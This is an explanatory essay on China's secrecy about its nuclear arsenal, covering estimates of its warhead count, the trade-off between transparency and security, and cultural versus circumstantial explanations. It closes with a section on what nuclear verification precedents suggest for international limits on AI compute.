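# China's record on transparency and arms control, and what it implies for limits on AI

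## What do transparency, verification and arms control mean, and where does China's arsenal stand?

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and has never published how many it holds. When other governments ask about them, Chinese officials mostly answer with statements of policy, above all a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. But China has let international inspectors into its chemical industry hundreds of times, and it hosts monitoring stations for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. This mixed record now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers and officials want states to agree on limits for the most powerful AI systems. China is one of the two countries that lead in building them, and the other parties to an agreement would want to check that China was keeping it.

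### The vocabulary of arms control

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons. The limits can cover a weapon's development, production, testing, deployment or use (Peach, 2026, *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*).

A *limit* is the restriction itself, and its wording determines what counts toward it. Under the 2010 New START treaty, the United States and Russia each agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads, the kind that long-range missiles and bombers carry. Warheads in storage did not count. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now caps the American, Russian or Chinese arsenal, as El Cronista noted in *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. China has never accepted a cap on the size of its arsenal.

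*Transparency* is a state's openness about its forces. Diplomats often conflate two kinds. *Transparency of intentions* is openness about policy and purpose, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. *Transparency of capabilities* is openness about the number, type, location and performance of weapons. In 2024, for example, the US government declassified its warhead count, which was 3,748 as of September 2023. Beijing ranks the first kind above the second. China's State Council Information Office, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), calls openness about intentions and policies the kind "of the most practical significance" at present, and holds that each state should decide voluntarily how much to disclose. The white paper gives no warhead count. This ranking matters for verification because outsiders can check a published number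 against what they observe, but they can't test a promise about wartime conduct before a war.

Some gestures don't fit neatly into either kind. In September 2024 China notified several countries, including the United States and France, before it fired an intercontinental ballistic missile into the Pacific. China disclosed the timing of one launch, which lowers the risk that someone mistakes a test for an attack, but very little about its missile force.

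A *declaration* is a state's formal statement to its treaty partners about its holdings or activities. Under New START, the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic forces to each other, and some of the data became public. Kristensen and Korda (2026) used those declarations for their annual estimates in *World nuclear forces* but lost that source when the treaty lapsed.

*Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, often by comparing a declaration with what can be observed. If a state declares three warheads on a missile, for example, an inspector looks at the missile and counts them. States can do part of this from a distance with *national technical means*, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote collection systems. An American satellite can count Russian missile silos without anyone's permission, but its photographs of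 closed silos can't show whether there are missiles inside or whether those missiles carry warheads.

To answer that kind of question, states use *on-site inspection*, in which outside inspectors visit a declared or suspected place. By the Chinese government's count, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had made 701 such visits in China by the end of 2024. Inspectors may also see secrets unrelated to what they are looking for. The usual remedy is *managed access*, a set of rules that lets the inspected state protect its secrets while the inspectors still answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, lets the inspected state cover sensitive displays and log off computers.

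A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. China's missile launchers in tunnels, spread across large mountain areas, are an example. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that even a much larger enemy could not be sure of destroying them all.

### China's nuclear forces

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang. It carried out its last known test there on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two months later. China has conducted 45 known tests, 23 in the atmosphere and 22 underground.

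The US government disputes that the series ended in 1996. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. A Chinese ambassador called the charge "completely groundless". The test-ban treaty's monitoring network recorded two small seismic events near Lop Nur that day. The treaty organisation said it could not confidently determine their cause because they were far below 500 tons of explosive force, the level at which it would expect to recognise a nuclear test. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic centre, said its data did not rule out a small natural earthquake. Washington has published no further evidence, so the documented count remains 45 tests.

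The best public estimate of the present arsenal is about 620 warheads. It comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit organisation whose staff publish a regular survey of each nuclear power. In the table behind the estimate, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the researchers assign 509 warheads to land-based missiles, 72 to submarines and 20 to bombers, and add 19 for weapons that are still arriving. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gives 620. Its figures for January 2026 put China beside the two largest nuclear powers as follows:

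| | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |

"Deployed" here means on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and China's figure in that column is especially uncertain. The military stockpile, which excludes retired warheads, is the fairest basis for comparison. On that basis, China has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States and a seventh as many as Russia. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country, although many of its new silos may still be empty.

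All the figures for China are outside estimates. Kristensen and colleagues base theirs on government statements, military parades, media and think-tank reports, and commercial satellite images. They also draw on private conversations with officials. They are more confident in these estimates than in their figures for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, but less confident than in those for the United States, Russia, Britain or France.

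Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead both the FAS and SIPRI estimates, so the match between them is not independent confirmation. The closest to a separate source is the Pentagon, whose 2025 report to Congress put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024, but even that is only partly independent. From the forces they can observe, the FAS researchers could reach a total above 600 only by assigning a large number of warheads, up to 160, to China's new silos. About a quarter of the 620 therefore depends on an assumption about what China has built for those silos. The Pentagon rarely publishes the evidence behind its numbers, because that could expose its sources. The FAS researchers warn of an echo chamber in which governments and independent analysts build on one another's estimates.

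Secrecy about numbers is common among nuclear powers and is spreading. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing its figures, and France followed in March 2026, as SIPRI noted in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Unlike them, China has never published a total, and since 2017 it has no longer reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chinese officials dismiss the Pentagon's reports as exaggerated, yet the government has not denied the expansion and has barely acknowledged the new silos.

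Outside observers agree most about the growth of China's arsenal. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. The Pentagon's estimates rise more steeply, from the "low 200s" of warheads in its 2020 report to more than 400 in 2022, more than 500 in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024, which is close to a tripling. The starting and latest figures are both estimates, so better counting could explain some of the rise, but not most of it. Since 2020, satellite images have shown China building about 350 new silos, most of them in three large fields in its northern deserts.

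The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. That is possible but would need a sharp acceleration. SIPRI's estimate rose only from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025, and the Pentagon also noted slower production in 2024. To reach 1,000, China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year. Filling all the new desert silos with single-warhead missiles would bring the total to a little under 800 on the FAS figures, and the rest would have to come from missiles with several warheads each, more submarines or other additions. Fissile material is a smaller obstacle. China's estimated stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium would allow roughly 1,000 warheads, though a much larger force would require new production.

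American forecasts of Chinese forces have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon later reported for that year. In 2022 the Pentagon projected 1,500 by 2035, but it has not repeated that projection in its reports since.

After meeting Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that China would catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons within ten years, as Hindustan Times reported in *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. Matching today's American stockpile by then would take about 300 new warheads a year, fifteen times the number SIPRI estimates China added in 2025. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the present expansion will lead to parity,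 and even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. The three leaders agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which falls short of a limit on weapons.

China's stated limit gives little indication of how much further its arsenal will grow. The government promises to keep its forces at the "minimum level required for national security" but has never given a number. Strategists call this minimum deterrence, in which a state keeps only enough weapons to deter an attack. As Peach observes, what counts as enough is subjective, and Chinese participants in a 2025 dialogue with American experts said the existing arsenal now seemed insufficient.

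### Limits on AI

Proposals to restrict AI often refer to *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Most of it comes from *AI chips*, processors designed to do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. In a *training run*, the chips process large amounts of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the numbers inside a model, called *model weights*, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. An *AI limit* is an agreed restriction on building or using AI systems, such as a cap on the compute in a single training run or a ban on a particular military use.

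People who propose AI limits look to nuclear precedents partly because there are few others. Nuclear treaties are the longest record of rival powers restricting a technology that each thought vital to its security, while each suspected the other would cheat. The Chinese government's 2025 white paper on arms control also sets out a position on AI, alongside outer space and cyberspace.

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI also both depend on physical inputs that are hard to make. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so analysts who cannot count China's warheads can still use its stocks of these materials to estimate how many it could build. Training the most advanced AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. The hope is that inspectors could track these chips and estimate an upper limit on the models that could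 be trained, much as they can estimate an upper limit on warheads from plutonium stocks.

How well this works is disputed, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in some obvious ways. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in moments, which nobody can do with a warhead. Better software lets the same chips train a stronger model, so a cap on compute becomes less restrictive over time. Plutonium has few civilian buyers, while AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. Banks, hospitals and armed forces all use them, often for work that looks the same from outside the building.

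## Why would a weaker state hide its forces?

*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019) reports that American experts often attribute to Chinese officials the view that "transparency is a tool of the strong to be used against the weak". The reasoning applies to any state with a small nuclear arsenal, which can deter a nuclear attack only if part of the arsenal would survive and could strike back. Survival depends largely on secrecy, because an attacker can usually destroy only the missiles it has located. A declaration or inspection that reassures a rival about the number of missiles may also reveal where they are.

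### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 probability of destroying each missile it has located, and each shot succeeds or fails independently. The attacker never hits a missile it hasn't located.

| Missiles in the force | Missiles the attacker has located | Average survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 10 | 11 | zero |
| 400 | 400 | 40 | effectively zero |

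The 12% is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times. If the attacker has found only half of the 20 missiles, the ten hidden ones survive, and on average one of the other ten does too. Secrecy matters less as a force grows. A state with 400 missiles would have forty left without hiding any. Hiding half of them would save another 180, but forty warheads landing on an enemy's cities would already be a catastrophe, so the extra ones add little to deterrence.

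How much less depends on how many warheads the attacker can spare, though hidden missiles survive however many it has. If the attacker fires two warheads at each located missile, and the second is as likely to succeed as the first, it has a 99% chance of destroying each one. It then has an 82% chance of destroying all 20 missiles in a fully located force, while a force of 400 would have four survivors on average. But attacking the larger force this way takes 800 warheads, 45% of all those the United States has deployed.

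A weaker state's most valuable secret is where its missiles are. Publishing the total number wouldn't reveal their locations, but it would have some military use to an enemy. An attacker that had found 18 missiles could check whether the force has 18 or 20, and a rival planning missile defences could better judge how many interceptors to build.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

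States rarely limit their weapons, and the usual explanation is that they fear their rivals will cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a state can dispel this fear by giving its rival enough access, so they try to explain why states refuse to give it. They model bargaining between two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it.

In each round, the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in a secret weapons programme. The monitoring state receives a signal that may reveal the investment. It can reward restraint by conceding more in whatever dispute divides the two states, or it can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

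δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds within one round, in which case everyone learns of it, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it if it doesn't succeed. S is the value a deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. W is what the first state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it would get under punishment, k is the programme's cost, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus k.

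Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the left side, so the deal fails if monitoring falls below a minimum level. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is harder to meet when a state can arm quickly or when the new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power.

The security requirement limits how open a state can be to inspection. Inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn how to attack a base or what other forces are there. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting this information than by keeping the deal, and it can't credibly promise not to. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that, no deal is possible. But if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

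The missile example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a rival will trust a cap of 20 missiles only if it can see 16 of them, while the owner wants an average of at least ten to survive an attack. With 16 located, fewer than six would survive on average. The owner can show at most eleven, so the two sides can't agree. An owner of 400 missiles could show 320, the same proportion as 16 of 20, and still expect 112 to survive.

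Coe and Vaynman find the same clash in the inspections of Iraq before the 2003 war. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that concealed weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

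Britain resisted inspection between the world wars because its military stocks had run so low that it feared France would stop believing its promise of help against Germany. A state may therefore hide its forces because they are weaker than others think, even if no one is looking for targets to attack.

Stronger states worry about inspectors too. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit Soviet missile sites at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept the same access to its own. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty only after American negotiators had narrowed their request to one production plant and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

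Most Cold War agreements avoided the problem by limiting things that each side could count from satellites. This works poorly for a state with a small hidden force, because the camouflage that protects its missiles also keeps satellites from counting them.

None of these cases involves China. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, and the trade-off may explain only part of the spending. They also assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm, but real evidence can be ambiguous, as with the two small seismic events near Lop Nur in 2020.

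### Wu Riqiang's studies of Chinese survivability

In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang examines how far China's own nuclear force depended on concealment, and how unsure an attacker must be before it holds back. He calls the probability that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation "first-strike uncertainty". "Assured retaliation" is a higher standard, under which some weapons would survive even a surprise attack and strike back.

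Wu lists four ways a state can reach that standard. It can build a very large arsenal, keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea, keep missiles in silos ready to launch on warning of an attack, or keep mobile missiles constantly moving. China did none of these in 2013. It had about 240 warheads and stored most of them away from the missiles, which gave political leaders firm control but would have slowed any response to a surprise attack. The Pentagon estimated that it had about 20 DF-5s, the silo-based missiles that could reach the continental United States.

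China relied on tunnels, camouflage and movement to hide its forces. Launcher crews, for example, were to stop and cover their vehicles when warned that a satellite would pass overhead. Wu contrasts this with the United States and the Soviet Union, which exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites. In his view, revealing the locations of Chinese silos would have weakened deterrence.

Wu compared the history of Chinese missiles with memoirs, leaders' statements and American intelligence estimates to find out how much uncertainty was enough. He looked for when leaders began to believe that China could retaliate. In 1969, when the Soviet Union made nuclear threats during a border conflict, China had two nuclear-capable bombers and a few medium-range missiles. Wu finds that neither side thought these could survive an attack and strike back. Premier Zhou Enlai spoke of resisting "to the end"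 and didn't mention nuclear retaliation.

By 1974, American intelligence credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". The main change was that China had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile. It had only about 25, and each needed a convoy of service trucks and about four hours of preparation before launch. Wu concludes that a few mobile missiles, hidden well enough that an enemy could not be confident of destroying them all, were enough to change foreign assessments.

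Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to gain the same confidence. Wu dates the change to the mid-1980s, when missile units could launch without technical help from the defence industry. By then China had about 110 DF-3s, eight longer-range DF-4s and two DF-5s. Foreign analysts could see that China had deployed missiles but not whether the crews could fire them. They assumed the missiles worked, so secrecy gave China a deterrent before its own leaders had confidence in it.

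The evidence for the 1974 threshold is thin. Soviet internal estimates are unavailable, and Wu relies on one American estimate and a later judgement by a Russian military scholar. The American estimate also concerned retaliation against the Soviet Union, since the DF-3 could not reach the continental United States.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate what China could have fired back after a hypothetical first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984, or by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured, and infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. Such results depend heavily on how many missiles the modeller assumes the attacker has found, and China tries to hide its missiles. Wu's latest scenario is also set well before China built its new silo fields, so his findings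 can't settle how vulnerable the present arsenal is.

These findings also raise a problem for the weaker-side argument, which can explain why China hid the missiles it had but not why it built so few. If survival mattered so much, why did China leave its force small and exposed for decades? Fravel and Medeiros ask a version of this question in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*. Wu answers that Chinese leaders wanted their weapons to survive but ranked political control higher and thought uncertain retaliation was enough.

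### When hiding is not enough

Missile defence raises the number of missiles that must survive. Suppose the attacker in the worked example can also shoot down ten incoming warheads. With half of the 20 missiles hidden, eleven survive but only one gets through on average, and there is a 35% chance that none do. About thirty missiles from the fully located force of 400 still get through. Better surveillance reduces the number that survive. If the attacker finds eight of the ten hidden missiles, average survivors fall from eleven to about four, and the owner may not know that its hiding places have been found.

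American policy gives China some reason to worry that the United States could disarm it. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, told colleagues that the United States had some ability to disarm China and could use it "to regulate their actions in local situations" (Wu, *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, 2013). Washington had still not decided whether to preserve an ability to destroy most of China's force when Glaser and Fetter (2016) analysed the question. The United States has also long resisted acknowledging that it is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation (Talmadge 2019, in *China and Nuclear Weapons*).

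*Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) warned that American advances could push China to enlarge its force or adopt a riskier posture, such as launching on warning. China has since enlarged its force. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, sees the build-up as an effort to secure China's ability to retaliate and to avoid American coercion, especially over Taiwan.

The new desert silos fit that reading, although their locations are already known and China hides only what is in them. An attacker would have to aim at all of them or risk missing the loaded ones.

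A weak state also has reasons to show some of its forces, because a force that nobody believes in can't deter. Wu argues that a new nuclear state must build and hide mobile missiles, but must also demonstrate that it can detonate a device and launch a missile. China paraded the DF-41, a mobile intercontinental missile, through Beijing in 2019. The next year, a former senior colonel said publicly that China could hit back after a nuclear attack (Liu 2020, *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back at a first strike*). Neither the parade nor the statement revealed where China's missiles would be in wartime.

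The biggest drawback of secrecy is that rivals plan for the worst. In 2009 the American diplomat James Steinberg said that China should be more open about its nuclear, space and cyber capabilities, or others would assume the worst. Some analysts did, claiming that China had thousands of warheads. Wu rebutted them using China's estimated stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which were enough for 450 to 640 weapons. After allowing for reserves of material, he put the arsenal at 200 to 300.

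China's secrecy also makes forecasts of its arsenal vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) started from 350 warheads in 2021 and projected between 620 and 1,250 by 2030. The current estimate is already about 620. In *China's Nuclear Ambiguity and its Implications for India*, Bommakanti and Desai (2021) argue that India must respond to the uncertainty by considering a change in its nuclear posture and the addition of cyber, electronic and space weapons. Worst-case assumptions about China's forces helped to deter an attack on it in the 1970s, but other countries can now use such assumptions to justify larger forces against it.

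Wu accepts that strict secrecy raises the chance of misjudgement in a conflict, although in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2021) he rates the risk of a conventional war accidentally turning nuclear as extremely low. In 2013 he proposed that China announce an upper limit on its warheads, promise not to enlarge its stockpile and explain how to tell its nuclear missiles from its conventional ones. In return, the United States would accept mutual vulnerability, limit its missile defences and long-range conventional strike weapons, and adopt no-first-use or something similar. None of the Chinese disclosures would reveal where any missile was, so Wu saw room for more openness than China has offered, even though he advocates concealment.

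China has so far become no more open about its numbers during the present build-up, although it should have if weakness were the only reason for its secrecy. Clarke (2025) suggests that Beijing may consider arms control with Washington only after it reaches at least parity. If so, the weaker-side argument would apply for a long time, because China is still far from parity. Chinese secrecy may also have causes unrelated to military weakness, such as political culture or the habits of a closed government.

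## Is Chinese secrecy a matter of culture or of circumstance?

Besides military weakness, the explanations for Chinese secrecy are Chinese ideas about war and trust, or the habits of the party-state. Either could outlast the weakness, so a rival that expects China to open up once its military catches up is assuming that weakness is the cause.

### Strategic culture

Some scholars explain a country's defence policy by its *strategic culture*. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston (2023), in *Caveat Emptor*, defines this as taken-for-granted ideas about military force that make some choices seem "uniquely realistic". The central ideas are a society's answers to three questions: how common conflict is, whether one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works.

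Chinese officials describe their tradition as peaceful, and China's State Council Information Office bases the country's arms control policy partly on a "cultural tradition of harmony". Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (2020, first published in 1995) tests that description against the Seven Military Classics, the standard texts of imperial China's military examinations, and against the memorials in which Ming dynasty (1368–1644) officials advised the emperor on dealing with the Mongols. The Strategy Bridge's *Relational Strategic Culture, Strategy-Making, and China* explains that if the teachings of Confucius and Mencius had guided these officials, they should have preferred defence, diplomacy and trade. Johnston found that Confucian language mostly served to justify decisions, while the underlying reasoning treated war as normal and force as effective. He called this outlook *parabellum*, from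 the Latin maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war".

Neither account is about secrecy. A tradition of harmony might help to explain a small arsenal, but it gives no obvious reason to hide one. A *parabellum* outlook does give a reason, but so does ordinary military calculation, so the two are hard to tell apart. Johnston's evidence is also limited to one dynasty's northern frontier, centuries before nuclear weapons.

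### Different assumptions about security

Chinese specialists have made a more modern case that ideas matter. In the introduction to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016), a collection of essays mostly by Chinese experts, the physicist Li Bin argues that China's differences with the United States go beyond military strength. He writes that American analysts look for enemies and measure their capability and intent, while Chinese analysts look for situations that leave their country vulnerable, above all falling behind in technology. China therefore studies new weapons without necessarily planning to deploy them. In the 1980s, for example, it mastered the neutron bomb, which is designed to kill mainly by radiation, but never deployed it.

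Wu Riqiang's chapter in the same book applies this to secrecy. Foreigners who asked what China's neutron bomb was for got no clear answer, Wu says, because China hadn't decided whether to deploy it. So some of what outsiders take for concealment may be indecision.

Wu also describes a habit of thought he calls holism, in which governments settle the overall relationship first and expect the details to follow. So Chinese officials want trust before transparency, while Americans expect transparency to build trust. Gallagher similarly reports that in a group of American and Chinese experts, the Chinese cared less about the number and location of American weapons than about whether Washington saw China as a partner or an adversary.

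The best evidence for this view comes from the 1980s and 1990s, when American visitors toured almost all of China's nuclear weapons research facilities, as well as its test sites. According to Wu, China knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers and let them in because relations were good. The exchanges ended after Congress's 1999 Cox Report accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which Beijing denied. China's arsenal was far weaker then than it is now, so weakness alone did not rule out openness. But visits to laboratories don't reveal where missiles are hidden, and China had its own reasons to learn from American weapons scientists.

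Gallagher extends the argument to deterrence. She holds that Chinese leaders see a narrow use for nuclear weapons and care more about rules for their use than about the relative size of arsenals. As evidence, she notes that China spent about 2% of its fast-growing economy on its military over three decades, when it could have afforded a larger arsenal. In 2019 she wrote that China had "not (yet)" begun a major nuclear build-up, but it has since done so. Her account is consistent with the build-up if Chinese experts have lost confidence that their weapons would survive an attack and get past American defences, but in that case a change in circumstances explains much of the build-up.

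### The party-state's habits

Wu's chapter also contains the most concrete evidence for a bureaucratic explanation. After 1949 the new government faced serious threats and classified all military matters as state secrets. Wu thinks this was reasonable at the time, but many of the rules survived through inertia. When he wrote, Chinese maps still omitted the headquarters of the missile force, though foreign leaders had visited it several times. China also lacked a proper procedure for declassifying documents, and no ministry or military department stood to gain from releasing them.

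A 2008 regulation required government bodies to report each year on how they disclosed information. In 2013 the Beijing city government received 16,888 information requests from the public. The ministries of defence and state security had published none of these annual reports by the time Wu wrote.

Some of this secrecy is better explained by a government unused to answering questions from the public than by fear of stronger powers. The destroyer *Guangzhou* received Russian visitors in 2007 but didn't open to the Chinese public until 2010. Fear of foreign enemies can't explain why a navy would show a ship to foreigners before its own citizens.

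The system also leaks. In 2014 a provincial environmental monitoring centre listed an inspection connected with the DF-41 missile on its website, apparently the first official confirmation that the missile existed. The site soon went offline. Wu suggests that the armed forces sometimes want to publicise new weapons and find informal disclosure easier than formal declassification. If so, some of the secrecy results from declassification procedures, which China could reform without any shift in the military balance.

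### What each explanation predicts

Most of these authors make no forecast about secrecy, so the predictions below are largely inferences from their arguments.

| Explanation | Expected effect of a stronger China |
|---|---|
| Military weakness | More openness, probably beginning with total numbers, once enough weapons would survive an attack |
| Tradition of harmony | Restraint in the size of the arsenal, with no clear prediction about secrecy |
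| *Parabellum* tradition | Continued secrecy, with some weapons on display to intimidate rivals |
| Different assumptions about security | Openness that rises and falls with trust in Washington |
| Party-state secrecy | Continued secrecy until the political system or its classification rules change |

According to Wu's chapter, Li Bin predicted that China would become more open as its weapons became harder to destroy, because their survival would then depend on hiding where they were and no longer on hiding how many there were. He also expected global business, the internet and commercial satellite images to make secrecy harder to keep.

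### The Soviet comparison

Like China, the Soviet Union was a communist state that began the nuclear age behind the United States. For most of the Cold War its leaders treated foreign inspection as spying. In 1955 Nikita Khrushchev rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. But in 1987 the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles and allowed American inspectors on Soviet soil.

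This seems to favor the weakness explanation, since the Soviet Union had caught up by then. Wu's chapter makes the related argument that the two superpowers could accept a high degree of openness about their forces because they relied on having roughly equal numbers.

The timing fits less well. The Soviet Union had reached rough parity by the early 1970s, but the arms control agreement it signed in 1972 relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. It accepted the INF inspections fifteen years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, begun to loosen censorship at home and looked for relief from the cost of the arms race. Weakness had not always ruled out inspection, either. In late 1962, when the Soviet Union was still well behind, Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, fewer than Washington wanted.

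Nuclear parity may have made inspection tolerable to the Soviet Union, but it took a change of leadership for Moscow to accept it. We can't tell from one case how much each contributed. Still, the case weakens the claim that Chinese secrecy needs a specifically Chinese cause, because the Soviet Union had no Confucian tradition and behaved in much the same way. Each country had a ruling communist party and a long period of nuclear inferiority.

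### China since 2019

China's own record is a second test, since China has sharply expanded its arsenal without publishing a total. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) compares China's arms control white papers from 1995, 2005 and 2025, and finds that their main principles hardly changed despite major changes in China's forces. It also finds that the latest white paper avoids foreign demands for openness about the arsenal. Li Bin's forecast has so far failed where it depended on a government decision. It has done better on technology, since commercial satellites revealed the new silo fields without Beijing's help.

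Defenders of the weakness explanation reply that it is too early to test their claim. Rust notes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control in 20 Years?* (2025) that Beijing rejects cuts to its own arsenal by pointing to the far larger American and Russian ones. Wu adds in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that Chinese nuclear specialists still worry about whether their forces will survive in future. American strategists are discussing adding warheads to target China's new silos, and Washington plans a missile defence system called Golden Dome.

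This is a good reason to keep hiding mobile missiles, but a weaker one for withholding a rounded total. In 2016 Wu himself thought an exact count could help an attacker but a rough figure would not. He suggested 300 or 500 warheads for the public ceiling he had proposed in 2013. By outside estimates, China now has more warheads than either ceiling would have allowed. A government that expected to expand its arsenal had a good reason not to announce a ceiling, whether or not it felt weak.

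The reply also needs a standard for when China is strong enough to be open. American defences can always improve, so "not yet strong enough" could excuse secrecy indefinitely. Li Bin's introduction offers one possible standard, the classic estimate that about 100 surviving weapons are enough to deter a nuclear attack. On present estimates, about one in six Chinese warheads would have to survive to meet it. The share would be higher after allowing for missile defence and for the many weapons that can't reach the United States. Outsiders can't tell whether China meets this standard, but it would at least put a limit on the excuse.

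The evidence supports two explanations for Chinese secrecy, neither of which depends on an ancient tradition. Vulnerability explains why China conceals where its missiles are, and helps explain why it admits inspectors to chemical plants. Bureaucratic habit better explains secrecy that has little military value, such as the blank space on the map.

### The trouble with "culture"

Johnston did much to make strategic culture a testable idea, and he is also one of its sharper critics. He says early work was unfalsifiable because it counted almost everything as part of the culture. An analyst could cite Confucian harmony if China published its warhead numbers and Sun Zi's advice on deception if it didn't. A chapter published by the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) finds that Chinese political argument is similarly flexible, because the Confucian tradition allows Beijing to present almost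 any use of force as defensive.

Johnston also rejects the idea that a country has a single strategic culture. He finds three strands in China: a Maoist and Leninist one that expects constant struggle, a more conventional concern with national interests, and a liberal one that trusts trade and international institutions to moderate conflict. Any of them may dominate at a given time. He warns that Americans and Chinese are especially prone to exaggerate their differences, with Americans imagining the Chinese as masters of long-term deception and Chinese officials describing Americans as natural hegemonists. He proposes testing culture against other possible causes, such as an adversary's actions, a leader's personality or an organisation's routines.

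Chinese nuclear thinking has changed within a generation. China traditionally kept its weapons on low alert and was prepared to wait days before retaliating. In his epilogue to the 2016 volume, Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes military authors moving towards the American and Russian idea of launching on warning, before enemy warheads land. By 2024, his *Chinese Nuclear Policy* listed rapid response and possible launch on warning among the changes in China's posture. A force that can launch before it is hit depends less on concealment, yet China remains secretive about the size of its force.

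### Can China learn a different view of arms control?

Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, treats China's approach as a tradition that formed through experience and can change the same way. That experience began with American nuclear threats in the 1950s. Later, in his account, the superpowers proposed limits on testing after doing enough testing of their own. Chinese leaders concluded that arms control was a way to hold China back, so they prioritized building their forces over reassuring others and kept a high level of secrecy.

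Wu calls the way out "nuclear learning". China would come to see arms control as a way to avoid nuclear war and costly arms races, which is an interest it shares with its rivals. It could learn this from its own past, from the Soviet-American record and from the war in Ukraine. In *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定*, a Chinese-language article on the Soviet-American talks, he argues that China's growing strength will make some form of participation in arms control hard to avoid, and that China has no experience of comparable two-sided negotiations. Zhao (2020) suggests China might also learn that helping to preserve agreements between other powers can serve its own interests. China never belonged to the INF Treaty, but the treaty's collapse left it with a larger security problem.

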